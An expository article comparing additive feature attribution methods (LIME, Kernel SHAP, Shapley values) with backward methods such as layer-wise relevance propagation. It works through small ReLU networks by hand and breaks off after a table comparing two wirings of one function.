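# Backward Attribution and Additive Feature Attribution: How They Differ and Why They Overlap

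## Two ways to give each input a share of a prediction

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes an input made up of features, such as the pixels of a scan or the entries on a loan application, and returns an output, such as a score for a disease or a risk of default. An attribution method gives each feature a number, called its attribution, for its share in that output. The attribution is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from an image, where attributions could help a doctor see which part of the image led to the result. If a network has a separate output for each class, each output has its own set of attributions.

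Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for giving each input a share of a prediction, and two well-known ways of grouping them rely on different criteria. Additive feature attribution methods are defined by the form of the explanation, which is a constant plus one number for every feature that is present. Backward attribution methods are defined by how they compute the explanation. They start with a quantity at the output of a neural network and pass it back through the network to the inputs. A backward procedure can produce numbers in the additive form, so a method can belong to both groups, only one or neither.

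*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sets two earlier attempts to unify the field side by side. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought six methods under the additive form. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) treated four methods as variants of one backward calculation. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation are in both groups.

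### Layers, gradients and the backward pass

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most important activation function for attribution is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with 0. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) explains that the bias can set a separate threshold for each neuron. With a bias of −1, a ReLU neuron outputs 0 unless its weighted inputs add up to more than 1. A forward pass is one run through the network from input to output.

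The gradient of the output contains a slope for each input, which is how fast the output would change if that input changed very slightly and the others stayed fixed. A backward pass finds all the slopes together, working from the output to the input one layer at a time. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes the step for a single layer. The layer receives the slope for each of its sums from the next layer, multiplies these slopes by its weights, adds up the products for each input, and passes the totals to the previous layer. Suppose the output rises by 2 for each unit of one neuron's sum and falls by 1 for each unit of another's. An input that feeds the first neuron with weight 3 and the second with weight 4 then has the slope 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. A ReLU leaves the slope unchanged if the sum was positive and sets it to 0 if the sum was negative.

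Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) note in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that the backward pass used to compute the slopes for the weights during training can also compute the slopes for the inputs. They add that automatic differentiation, the general technique behind this pass, increases the computation needed to run a program by only a small constant factor. The obvious alternative is to nudge each input in turn and rerun the network, which takes more runs as the number of inputs grows.

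A feature's slope is different from its share of the prediction. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more capital if it goes into x₂. But an investor who puts $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂ ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from x₁ and $10,000 from x₂. In a linear model, a feature's share is its weight times its value, at least when the comparison is with investing nothing. The shares are open to dispute in a network with ReLUs, which is not linear.

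### Baseline, mask and completeness

Having invested nothing is an example of a baseline, or reference, which is an input that stands for "feature absent". Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list of numbers, one per feature, for the prediction at an input x relative to a baseline x′. They include the baseline because, they argue, people who blame an outcome on a cause already have in mind what would have happened without it. The baseline might be all black for an image and a vector of zeros for text. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used all zeros for handwritten digits, since zero is the background of those images, but for DNA sequences they used the expected frequency of each of the four letters.

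The choice of baseline can greatly change each feature's share, even when the model and prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), both features have changed, and the rise from 0 to 1 needed both changes. Against the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ has changed, and it accounts for the whole rise. Covert and colleagues describe methods that don't use a single baseline. Some average the output over many replacement values, and others train a separate model for each subset of the features. A single fixed baseline is the simplest choice, and the arithmetic can be done by hand.

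A mask is a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per feature. A 1 keeps the feature's value, and a 0 replaces it with the baseline value. For the input (3, 2) and the baseline (0, 0), the mask 10 produces the masked input (3, 0). With M features there are 2^M masks, which is four for two features and more than a million for twenty. A feature can be a single number in the model's input or something larger, such as a word in a text or a patch of an image, which the mask keeps or replaces as a whole.

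Completeness is the requirement that the attributions add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. If φᵢ is the attribution of feature i and f is the model,

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = f(x) − f(x′).

The property has several names. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "completeness", and Shrikumar and colleagues call it "summation-to-delta", where delta is the difference from the reference. Lundberg and Lee (2017) call it "local accuracy". In game theory, where the problem is to divide a group's winnings among the players, it is called "efficiency". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, value the property because it gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution, so an attribution of 0.3 is 0.3 units of the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues say the property matters most when the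 score itself is used, not just the top label, as when a model sets insurance premiums from credit data.

Completeness is still a weak constraint. It is one equation, and there are as many unknowns as features.

### The additive definition

Lundberg and Lee start from the idea that an explanation of a model is itself a model, a simpler one that approximates the original. They call it the explanation model. The kind they have in mind is a linear surrogate, a linear function of the mask that stands in for the real model around one input. Their Definition 1 states that additive feature attribution methods have an explanation model of the form

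g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ,

where z′ is a mask, the sum runs over the M features, and each φᵢ is a real number. In words: begin with the constant φ₀, go through the features, and add φᵢ for each one that is present. An absent feature adds nothing. No term depends on two features at once, so a feature adds the same amount whatever company it is in. A second function, which they write h_x, turns the mask back into an input that the model can read, and this is where the baseline comes in.

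The attributions satisfy completeness if φ₀ is the output at the baseline and g agrees with the model when every feature is present. Definition 1 requires neither condition. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) has the same formula and lists agreement at the full input as a separate assumption, called efficiency. The 2017 paper also lists it as a separate property. Lundberg and Lee note that local explanation methods try to keep g close to the model for masks near the full one, but the definition sets no limit on the error. It is therefore unclear how much it means for a method to fit the definition, and DeepLIFT is the test case.

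The definition also doesn't specify how to compute the coefficients φᵢ. Surrogate-fitting methods run the model on masked inputs and choose the coefficients that bring g as close as possible to the model's outputs. But a method that never runs the model on a masked input can also produce numbers to use as coefficients in the same formula. Sarpong and Commey point out that several of the best-known methods share the form of g and differ in how they compute the coefficients.

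### The backward definition

Ancona and colleagues define backpropagation-based methods, the ones that "backward attribution" refers to, by their procedure, which computes the attributions of all input features in a single forward and backward pass through the network. A footnote adds that some methods need several passes, but the number does not depend on how many features there are. The backward pass may carry the ordinary gradient or some other quantity that obeys a different rule at each layer. Backward methods differ mainly in their choice of rule.

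Methods that alter the input and observe the output, by contrast, can need many runs of the network. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, which has 10,000 features, changing the pixels from baseline to input one at a time takes 10,000 runs. Sundararajan and colleagues say their own backward method, Integrated Gradients, takes 20 to 300 calls. Fitting a surrogate also takes more runs as the number of features grows. With 10,000 features, the surrogate has 10,001 unknown coefficients, and determining them takes at least 10,001 masked runs unless one imposes some further restriction.

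Backward methods are faster, but Ancona and colleagues concede that one can hardly relate their results directly to a change in the output. A method that removes a feature and reruns the model measures that change. Backward methods also need access to the network's weights and internal values, whereas a surrogate-fitting method needs only the model's outputs and so also works on models that are not neural networks.

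### Three questions for any method

The two definitions concern different things, so checking a method's properties one by one is safer than asking which group it belongs to.

1. Do the attributions sum to the change in output between baseline and input?
2. Does the method choose them to fit the model's outputs on masked inputs?
3. Does it compute them through the network's internals?

The sum is easy to check for any one prediction, but only a proof can show that it holds for all of them. A method is surrogate-fitting, and therefore additive in the sense of Definition 1, if it is fitted on masked inputs. It is backward if it passes a quantity back from the output through the model's internals. Having one of these properties does not establish the others. A fit can closely match most masked outputs while its shares still fail to add up to the total, and Sarpong and Commey point out that some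 backward methods satisfy completeness while others do not.

### Two small models

Two models with two features each are enough to show most of the differences between methods, and each is small enough that a reader can run all four masks by hand.

The first is the minimum network, y = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For non-negative inputs, it returns the smaller of the two, because the second term subtracts the excess when x₁ is larger and is 0 otherwise. Shrikumar and colleagues draw the same network without the ReLU around the first x₁, and Sundararajan and colleagues also use the minimum of two numbers to compare methods. The input to explain is (3, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0).

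| Features present | Masked input | Output of the minimum network |
|---|---|---|
| both | (3, 2) | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| x₁ only | (3, 0) | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| x₂ only | (0, 2) | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The network's output of 2 has to be divided between two features, neither of which produces any output alone. Completeness requires only that the two shares sum to 2, so (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and even (5, −3) all satisfy it. Any linear surrogate g must be wrong for at least one mask, because matching the three rows of the table with something missing forces φ₀, φ₁ and φ₂ to be 0, and g then gives 0 for the full input, where the network gives 2. Ancona and colleagues explain that, in general, one number per feature does not provide enough degrees of freedom to capture interactions between features.

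The other model is the threshold neuron, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). It adapts an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, who use one input and a bias of −10 rather than −1. The input to explain is (1, 2), again with the baseline (0, 0).

| Features present | Masked input | Output of the threshold neuron |
|---|---|---|
| both | (1, 2) | ReLU(2) = 2 |
| x₁ only | (1, 0) | ReLU(0) = 0 |
| x₂ only | (0, 2) | ReLU(1) = 1 |
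| neither | (0, 0) | ReLU(−1) = 0 |

There are again 2 units to share, but now one feature produces output on its own. x₂ alone exceeds the threshold by 1 and gives an output of 1, while x₁ alone only reaches the threshold and gives 0. A surrogate that matches the last three rows has φ₀ = 0, φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = 1, so it gives 1 for the full input, half of the true output. The bias adds a difficulty that the minimum network does not have. The weighted inputs sum to 1 + 2 = 3, and the bias subtracts 1 to give the output of 2. That 1 belongs to neither feature, so a method whose attributions must sum to 2 needs a rule for assigning it to x₁, x₂ or both.

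## LIME and Kernel SHAP, which fit a linear model to masked inputs

No linear surrogate matches either running example on all four masks, so the attributions depend largely on how much weight the fit gives to each mask. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear surrogate, and they differ mainly in these weights.

### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for explaining the predictions of any classifier without using its internals. For text, LIME treats each word as a feature. For images, the features are super-pixels, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME masks a super-pixel by greying it out.

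LIME explains one prediction in five steps:

1. It draws masks at random, choosing first how many features to keep and then which ones.
2. It turns each mask into an input and runs the model on it.
3. It weights each masked input by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. It fits a linear function of the mask to the model's outputs, making the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible while allowing at most K non-zero coefficients.
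5. It reports the coefficients as the attributions.

Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME first selects K features using lasso, a regression with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients of those K features by ordinary least squares. LIME limits the number of features because readers can't take in hundreds of weights. Ribeiro and colleagues treat ease of understanding and local fidelity (how well the explanation matches the model near the input) as separate goals, and LIME makes a trade-off between them.

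One example in the LIME paper is a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned to rely partly on message headers.

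Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases that LIME can't handle. If a model labels sepia-toned images as "retro", no set of super-pixels explains the label, because the tone is in all of them. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. LIME can at least measure the error of its fit on the masks it drew and show the user that error.

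### LIME's fit on the minimum network

Two features have only four possible masks, so we can use them all instead of sampling. If the masks have equal weight and there is no limit on the coefficients, each feature's coefficient is the average output with the feature present minus the average output with it absent. For x₁ in the minimum network, that is (2 + 0)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 1, and x₂ also gets 1. The intercept φ₀ must be −0.5 so that the surrogate's average output matches the network's.

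| Mask | Minimum network | Surrogate −0.5 + z′₁ + z′₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 00 | 0 | −0.5 |

The surrogate gives 1.5 for the full input, where the network gives 2, so it fails local accuracy. The coefficients sum to 2, the change in output, but only because the surrogate is 0.5 too low at both the input and the baseline, and the errors cancel.

LIME gives more weight to masks close to the full input, which removes that coincidence. Suppose the weight halves with each absent feature, so the full mask has weight 1, the single-feature masks ½ and the empty mask ¼. The best fit then has an intercept of about −0.89 and coefficients of 1.33 each. The coefficients sum to 2.67, but the output changed by only 2, so the best fit violates completeness.

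The limit K can also change the answer. With equal weights and K = 1, the surrogate keeps either x₁ or x₂ with a coefficient of 1, and both choices fit the network's outputs equally well.

### Shapley values and the uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee kept LIME's regression but chose the weights so that the coefficients would be Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced to game theory in 1953. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when features are added one at a time, taken over all orders. Two features have only two orders:

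| Order | Minimum network | Threshold neuron |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | x₁ adds 0, x₂ adds 2 | x₁ adds 0, x₂ adds 2 |
| x₂, then x₁ | x₂ adds 0, x₁ adds 2 | x₂ adds 1, x₁ adds 1 |
| Average for (x₁, x₂) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |

For M features, let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

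where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee justify this choice with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the surrogate equals the model's output when every feature of the input is present.
- Missingness: a feature that is already absent from the input being explained, such as a word that is not in the text, gets an attribution of 0.
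- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" states in its Theorem 1 that only one additive explanation satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and that its coefficients are the Shapley values. The paper concludes that any additive method that produces other numbers must violate local accuracy or consistency.

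The theorem assumes a fixed rule for turning masks into inputs, so each baseline has its own Shapley values. It also doesn't show that the surrogate is close to the model. For the minimum network, the Shapley surrogate is z′₁ + z′₂, which is exact for the full and empty masks but gives 1 instead of 0 for each single-feature mask. Local accuracy makes the overall fit worse here, with squared errors that sum to 2, compared with 1 for the equal-weight fit.

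The theorem as worded also has a gap. A rule that always adds x₁ before x₂, and gives each feature whatever it adds at its turn, assigns (0, 2) for the minimum network. This rule satisfies local accuracy and missingness. It also satisfies consistency, because a feature that adds more in every combination also adds more at its own turn. But it violates symmetry, which requires that two features with the same effect in every combination receive the same attribution. Both Covert and colleagues and Sarpong and Commey list symmetry among the Shapley axioms. Lundberg and Lee build on a 1985 theorem by H. Peyton Young that includes symmetry, and argue in a supplement that symmetry is redundant in their setting. The fixed-order rule suggests that the uniqueness claim does need it.

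### Kernel SHAP

The Shapley formula and LIME's regression look like unrelated calculations. Theorem 2 in Lundberg and Lee connects them. If the regression has no penalty and gives a mask with |z′| features present the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|)],

where C(M, |z′|) is the number of masks of that size, then the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. This weighting is called the Shapley kernel, and the resulting method is Kernel SHAP (SHAP is short for SHapley Additive exPlanations). Lundberg and Lee note that Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988.

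The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask because the denominator is 0. The surrogate therefore has to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the input, which guarantees completeness. For the other masks, the kernel is symmetric. With four features, a mask that keeps one or three of them has weight ¼, and a mask that keeps two has weight ⅛, but LIME's weight keeps falling as more features are removed.

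Both running examples have two features, so Kernel SHAP gives each single-feature mask a weight of ½. For the minimum network, the linear model must match the network's output exactly at the baseline, which gives φ₀ = 0, and at the input, which gives φ₁ + φ₂ = 2. Minimising ½(0 − φ₁)² + ½(0 − φ₂)² subject to this constraint gives φ₁ = φ₂ = 1.

For the threshold neuron, φ₀ is again 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ is again 2, but x₂ alone produces an output of 1. Kernel SHAP therefore minimises ½(0 − φ₁)² + ½(1 − φ₂)². Substituting φ₂ = 2 − φ₁ gives the solution (0.5, 1.5), the same as the average over the two orders. Each attribution is 0.5 below its weighted input, so Kernel SHAP assigns half of the bias to each feature.

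### One regression, many methods

Covert and colleagues place both methods in a larger class they call removal-based explanations. Three choices define each method: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines (such as a single prediction or the loss over a whole dataset), and how it summarises the results. They describe 26 existing methods this way. LIME and Kernel SHAP examine a single prediction. LIME for images replaces absent patches with a default value and summarises by fitting a linear model, while Kernel SHAP averages the model's output over values from the data and summarises with Shapley values.

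They also show that an unpenalised linear fit reproduces several other summaries if one changes the weights. If only the full mask and the masks with one feature absent count, each coefficient is the drop in output from removing that feature alone. If only the empty mask and the masks with one feature present count, it is the rise from adding that feature alone. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value, which game theorists first used to measure voting power. Applied to the two running examples, where the output changes by 2, these weightings give:

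| Masks that count in the fit | Minimum network | Threshold neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Full mask and one feature absent | (2, 2), sum 4 | (1, 2), sum 3 |
| All, with the weight halved per absent feature | (1.33, 1.33), sum 2.67 | (0.67, 1.67), sum 2.33 |
| All, with equal weights | (1, 1), sum 2 | (0.5, 1.5), sum 2 |
| All, with the Shapley kernel | (1, 1), sum 2 | (0.5, 1.5), sum 2 |
| Empty mask and one feature present | (0, 0), sum 0 | (0, 1), sum 1 |

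Banzhaf and Shapley values are always the same for two features but can differ for three. For a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, with input (2, 2, 2) and an all-zero baseline, equal weights give Banzhaf values of 0.5 each, which sum to 1.5, whereas the Shapley values are ⅔ each and sum to 2.

Gradient and propagation methods are not among the 26 removal-based methods. Covert and colleagues mention that some researchers regard a gradient as the effect of an infinitely small perturbation, but their framework covers methods that remove whole features. An earlier, shorter version, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), states more broadly that virtually all explanation methods, apart from models interpretable by design, perturb the input in some way. Neither version lists layer-wise relevance propagation or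 DeepLIFT as removal-based, although Lundberg and Lee had counted both as additive.

### Only the outputs matter

Because LIME and Kernel SHAP use only the model's outputs, they satisfy what Sarpong and Commey call implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions. For example, the minimum network can be rewired as ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which subtracts the excess from x₂ instead of x₁ but still returns the smaller number for non-negative inputs. All four masked outputs stay the same, so Kernel SHAP still gives (1, 1). A method that passes a quantity back through the network goes through different neurons in the two versions, so its attributions are not guaranteed to match.

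The invariance holds for the exact answer, but if the method samples its masks, two runs on the same network can give slightly different numbers. Because the method uses only the model's outputs on masked inputs, two models that agree on all of those inputs get the same explanation, even if they behave quite differently elsewhere.

### Model runs and sampling error

An exact fit needs all 2^M masks, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact Shapley values generally infeasible above 20 features. Some types of model are exceptions. For example, TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute the values quickly. For most models, one has to sample masks. Ribeiro and colleagues report that LIME used 5,000 masks to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, but took around 10 minutes per image for Inception, a large image classifier from Google.

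One way to estimate Shapley values is to draw random feature orders and average what each feature adds to the output. Sarpong and Commey note that this estimate is right on average and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. Kernel SHAP samples masks instead. Because it matches the model exactly at the input and the baseline, its attributions still sum to the difference between those two outputs, and sampling error affects only how that difference is divided among the features.

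Lundberg and Lee tested how quickly such estimates converge. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and the other only 3 of 100. For each number of model runs, they estimated one feature's attribution 200 times with Kernel SHAP, Shapley sampling and LIME. Kernel SHAP was more accurate than Shapley sampling for the same number of runs, particularly with an added penalty that favours few non-zero coefficients. LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values, and more runs can't be expected to close that gap, because LIME's weights define a different target. The test is good evidence that the regression needs fewer model runs than Shapley sampling, at least on small trees, but it doesn't show whether Shapley values are the right thing to estimate.

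Another option is to approximate Shapley values with a backward pass, as Deep SHAP does by building on DeepLIFT.

### What replaces an absent feature

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values without a single baseline, as the Shapley values of an average output over the data, and there are two common ways to take that average. Marginal removal fills the absent features with values from the data, regardless of the values of the features that are present. Conditional removal uses only values that occur together with the present ones:

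marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Here E is an average over the data, x_S contains the present features, and X_rest contains the absent ones. The two agree if the features are independent. Filling absent features with their mean values, as some single-baseline methods do, gives the same result as both if the features are independent and the model is linear.

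When features are correlated, the choice between marginal and conditional removal can determine whether a feature gets any credit. For example, a model might return x₁ and ignore x₂, with data in which the two are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. The input to explain is (1, 1), and the average output is 0.5. Under marginal removal, knowing x₂ does not change the expected output, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0). Under conditional removal, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so either feature alone raises the expected output to 1. The Shapley values are then (0.25, 0.25), which gives x₂ half the credit even though the model ignores it.

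Covert and colleagues argue for conditional removal because it is the only approach that keeps the model's predictions for different sets of features consistent with one another and with the distribution of the data. They concede that it can make an unused feature look important. This is useful for checking whether a model's decisions track a sensitive attribute such as race, even if the model does not rely on it as an input, but it is misleading for understanding how the model calculates its output. Marginal removal is better for that purpose, but it runs the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. Kernel SHAP uses marginal removal by default, partly because the conditional averages are hard to estimate. Averaging over 100 rows of data requires 100 model runs for each mask.

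Covert and colleagues found that the method of removing features affected the explanations. They trained a model to predict from 12 features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then explained 256 predictions using six removal methods. Two of the methods, using fixed default values and drawing values uniformly from each feature's range, produced very different explanations from the other four. Marginal removal gave nearly the same results as drawing each absent feature separately from the data, so the dependence between features mattered little for this model.

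The same choice can determine the outcome of a test that compares explanations. Covert and colleagues compared two sets of Shapley values on handwritten digits. One set absent pixels to zero, and the other used a second network trained to cope with missing pixels. They removed the pixels that each explanation ranked highest and measured the classifier's loss, with a higher score meaning that the explanation had found pixels that mattered. When the test set removed pixels to zero, the zero-based explanation scored 10.3 and the network-based one scored 4.4. When the test used the second network, the zero-based explanation scored 0.5 and the network-based one scored 3.2.

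### Do people agree with Shapley values?

Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with human judgement. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to divide credit in two simple cases:

- Sickness score (30 participants): the score is 5 if a patient has either fever or cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 with neither. The patient has both.
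- Shared profit (52 participants): three men earn a dollar for each question that the best of them gets right. They get 5, 4 and 0 right, so the profit is $5.

The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom and $3, $2 and $0 for the three men. Lundberg and Lee compared each method's attributions with the most common human answer in each case, and found much stronger agreement with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

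They state their assumption that a good explanation of a model should be consistent with the explanations of people who understand that model. One can object that matching people's intuition is not evidence of faithfulness to a model. The participants knew the entire rule and were asked to divide the credit, so their answers may reflect what they consider fair. In the sickness case, removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5. A fit that halves the weight for each absent feature gives each symptom −0.33, which reflects this increase, while the Shapley value of +1 reflects the rise from 0 to 2. Both are accurate about the rule, and the answers of 30 people can't make one more faithful than the other.

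Nobody knows a real classifier's rule in advance, and an explanation may be most useful when it is surprising. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier exposed a fault because it highlighted words that no person would have chosen.

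## Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back layer by layer

LIME and Kernel SHAP use only the model's inputs and outputs, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also uses the values inside it. LRP runs the network once on the real input, records the value of every neuron, and uses those values to divide the output among the input features. It needs no masked inputs or chosen baseline.

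Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to find which pixels of an image count for or against a classification. They assume a classifier whose score is positive if the object is present and negative if it is absent, so a score of 0 means the greatest uncertainty. LRP divides the whole score, measured from 0, among the pixels.

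### Conservation allows many answers

The quantity that LRP passes back is called relevance. The output neuron's relevance is the score f(x), and the total must stay the same from layer to layer:

f(x) = sum over the last hidden layer = … = sum over the inputs.

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints. Each neuron j sends a share of its relevance, written R_i←j, to every neuron i that feeds into it. The shares that j sends must add up to j's relevance, a rule called conservation. The relevance of i is the sum of the shares it receives. Any formula for the shares that meets these conditions counts as LRP.

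An explanation can satisfy conservation and still be poor. Suppose a linear classifier has two features that contribute 5 and −3, for a score of 2. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives 1.25 and 0.75. These sum to 2, but the second feature appears as evidence for the object even though it lowered the score. Dividing in proportion to the signed contributions gives 5 and −3, which also sum to 2. Bach and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue for signed contributions.

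### The four rules

Let z_ij be the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, meaning the output of i times the weight between them. Let z_j be the sum of all contributions to j plus its bias b_j. The **basic rule** is

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j.

An input that supplies half of z_j gets half of neuron j's relevance, and one whose contribution has the opposite sign to z_j gets relevance of the opposite sign. The rule does not use the slope of the activation function, so it also works for activation functions that are not differentiable.

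The basic rule can produce huge numbers if the contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.99 and no bias, z_j is 0.01, and the two inputs get 500 and −499 times R_j. The **ε rule** adds a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero:

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε) × R_j if z_j ≥ 0, and z_ij / (z_j − ε) × R_j otherwise.

With ε = 0.1, the two multiples shrink to about 45 and −45, but some relevance disappears at each layer. If ε is very large, almost all of it disappears. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) presents this loss as useful because it removes weak or contradictory contributions and leaves a sparser, less noisy map.

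Ancona and colleagues show that a z_j near 0 is less of a problem than it appears from the formula if the network uses only ReLU or tanh. The neuron's output is then also near 0, so it has little relevance to divide, and the ratio of its output to z_j stays bounded. The ratio is unbounded for a sigmoid, which outputs ½ when z_j is 0. In their experiments, the ε rule failed to give meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid or softplus activations.

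The **αβ rule** deals with cancellation by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i←j = (α × z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ + β × z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻) × R_j, with α + β = 1.

Here z_ij⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and 0 otherwise, z_j⁺ is the sum of all positive contributions to j, including a positive bias, and z_ij⁻ and z_j⁻ are the negative counterparts. Contributions of 5 and −4.99 no longer cancel, because they have separate denominators. The user can also choose how much weight to give negative evidence. Setting α = 1 and β = 0, called the positive-only rule in the rest of this section, ignores it. Some later papers, including *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), put a minus sign in front of β and require α − β = 1 instead, so β = 1 in their notation is β = −1 in the original.

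Under the αβ rule, the two shares add up to R_j only if j has contributions of both signs. With α = 2, β = −1 and no negative contributions, the inputs get 2R_j in total because there is no negative share to cancel the extra R_j.

The **γ rule** came later and lies between the basic rule and the positive-only rule. Sarpong and Commey describe it as amplifying positive contributions by a multiplier γ. In the notation used here,

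R_i←j = (z_ij + γ z_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ z_j⁺) × R_j.

With γ = 0, this is the basic rule, and as γ grows, it approaches the positive-only rule. A positive γ reduces the cancellation that makes the basic rule unstable, but still includes the negative contributions that the positive-only rule leaves out.

In practice, people often mix the rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to classifiers of tissue images, uses the ε rule with ε = 1 for the final fully connected layer and the αβ rule for the convolutional layers before it. Sarpong and Commey report that such mixtures were more faithful in experiments than any single rule. But a mixture also has more settings to choose, and each can change the attributions.

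### What the first heatmaps showed

Bach and colleagues applied LRP to neural networks and also to an older kind of image classifier, which counts how often certain small visual patterns occur in an image. In one experiment they trained such a classifier on tiles of 102 × 102 pixels. A tile was positive if it contained at least one polygon and negative if it contained only circles or nothing. The training labels did not include the shapes' locations, but the heatmap still showed positive relevance near polygons, weakly negative relevance near circles and almost none in empty areas. This experiment used a Taylor approximation for the top layer and LRP for the layers below.

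The heatmaps for photographs were less tidy. Blue sky seemed to count as evidence for an aeroplane, and patches of wood and plaster that resembled fur counted as evidence for a cat. A classifier could plausibly have these faults, and heatmaps are useful for finding them. But these examples are weaker evidence that the relevance scores are correct, because nobody knows how much relevance the sky should have received.

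### The minimum network, neuron by neuron

Call the two hidden neurons of the minimum network h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so that y = h₁ − h₂. At the input (3, 2), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and y is 2. The basic rule works backward from there:

1. The output starts with relevance 2. Its contributions are 3 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, which sum to 2. So h₁ gets 3 and h₂ gets −1.
2. The only input to h₁ is x₁, which gets all 3.
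3. The contributions to h₂ are 3 from x₁ and −2 from x₂, which sum to 1. Multiplying them by h₂'s relevance of −1 gives −3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.
4. The totals are 3 − 3 = 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

The basic rule therefore gives (0, 2). This fits how the function behaves near the input, where the output equals x₂ and small changes to x₁ have no effect.

Under the positive-only rule, h₁ gets all of the relevance because only h₁ contributes positively to the output. It passes that relevance to x₁. The result is (2, 0), whereas the basic rule gave (0, 2) and Kernel SHAP gave (1, 1). Both LRP answers sum to 2 and obey conservation.

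### Two wirings of one function

Rewiring the minimum network as ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) can change LRP's attributions, although it did not change Kernel SHAP's. At (3, 2), the first hidden neuron now outputs 2 and the second outputs ReLU(−1) = 0, so LRP passes all the relevance through the first neuron to x₂.

| Rule | Original network | Rewired network |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
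| ε = 1 | (0.5, 0.67) | (0, 0.89) |
| γ = 1 | (1.8, 0.2) | (0, 2) |
| Positive-only | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

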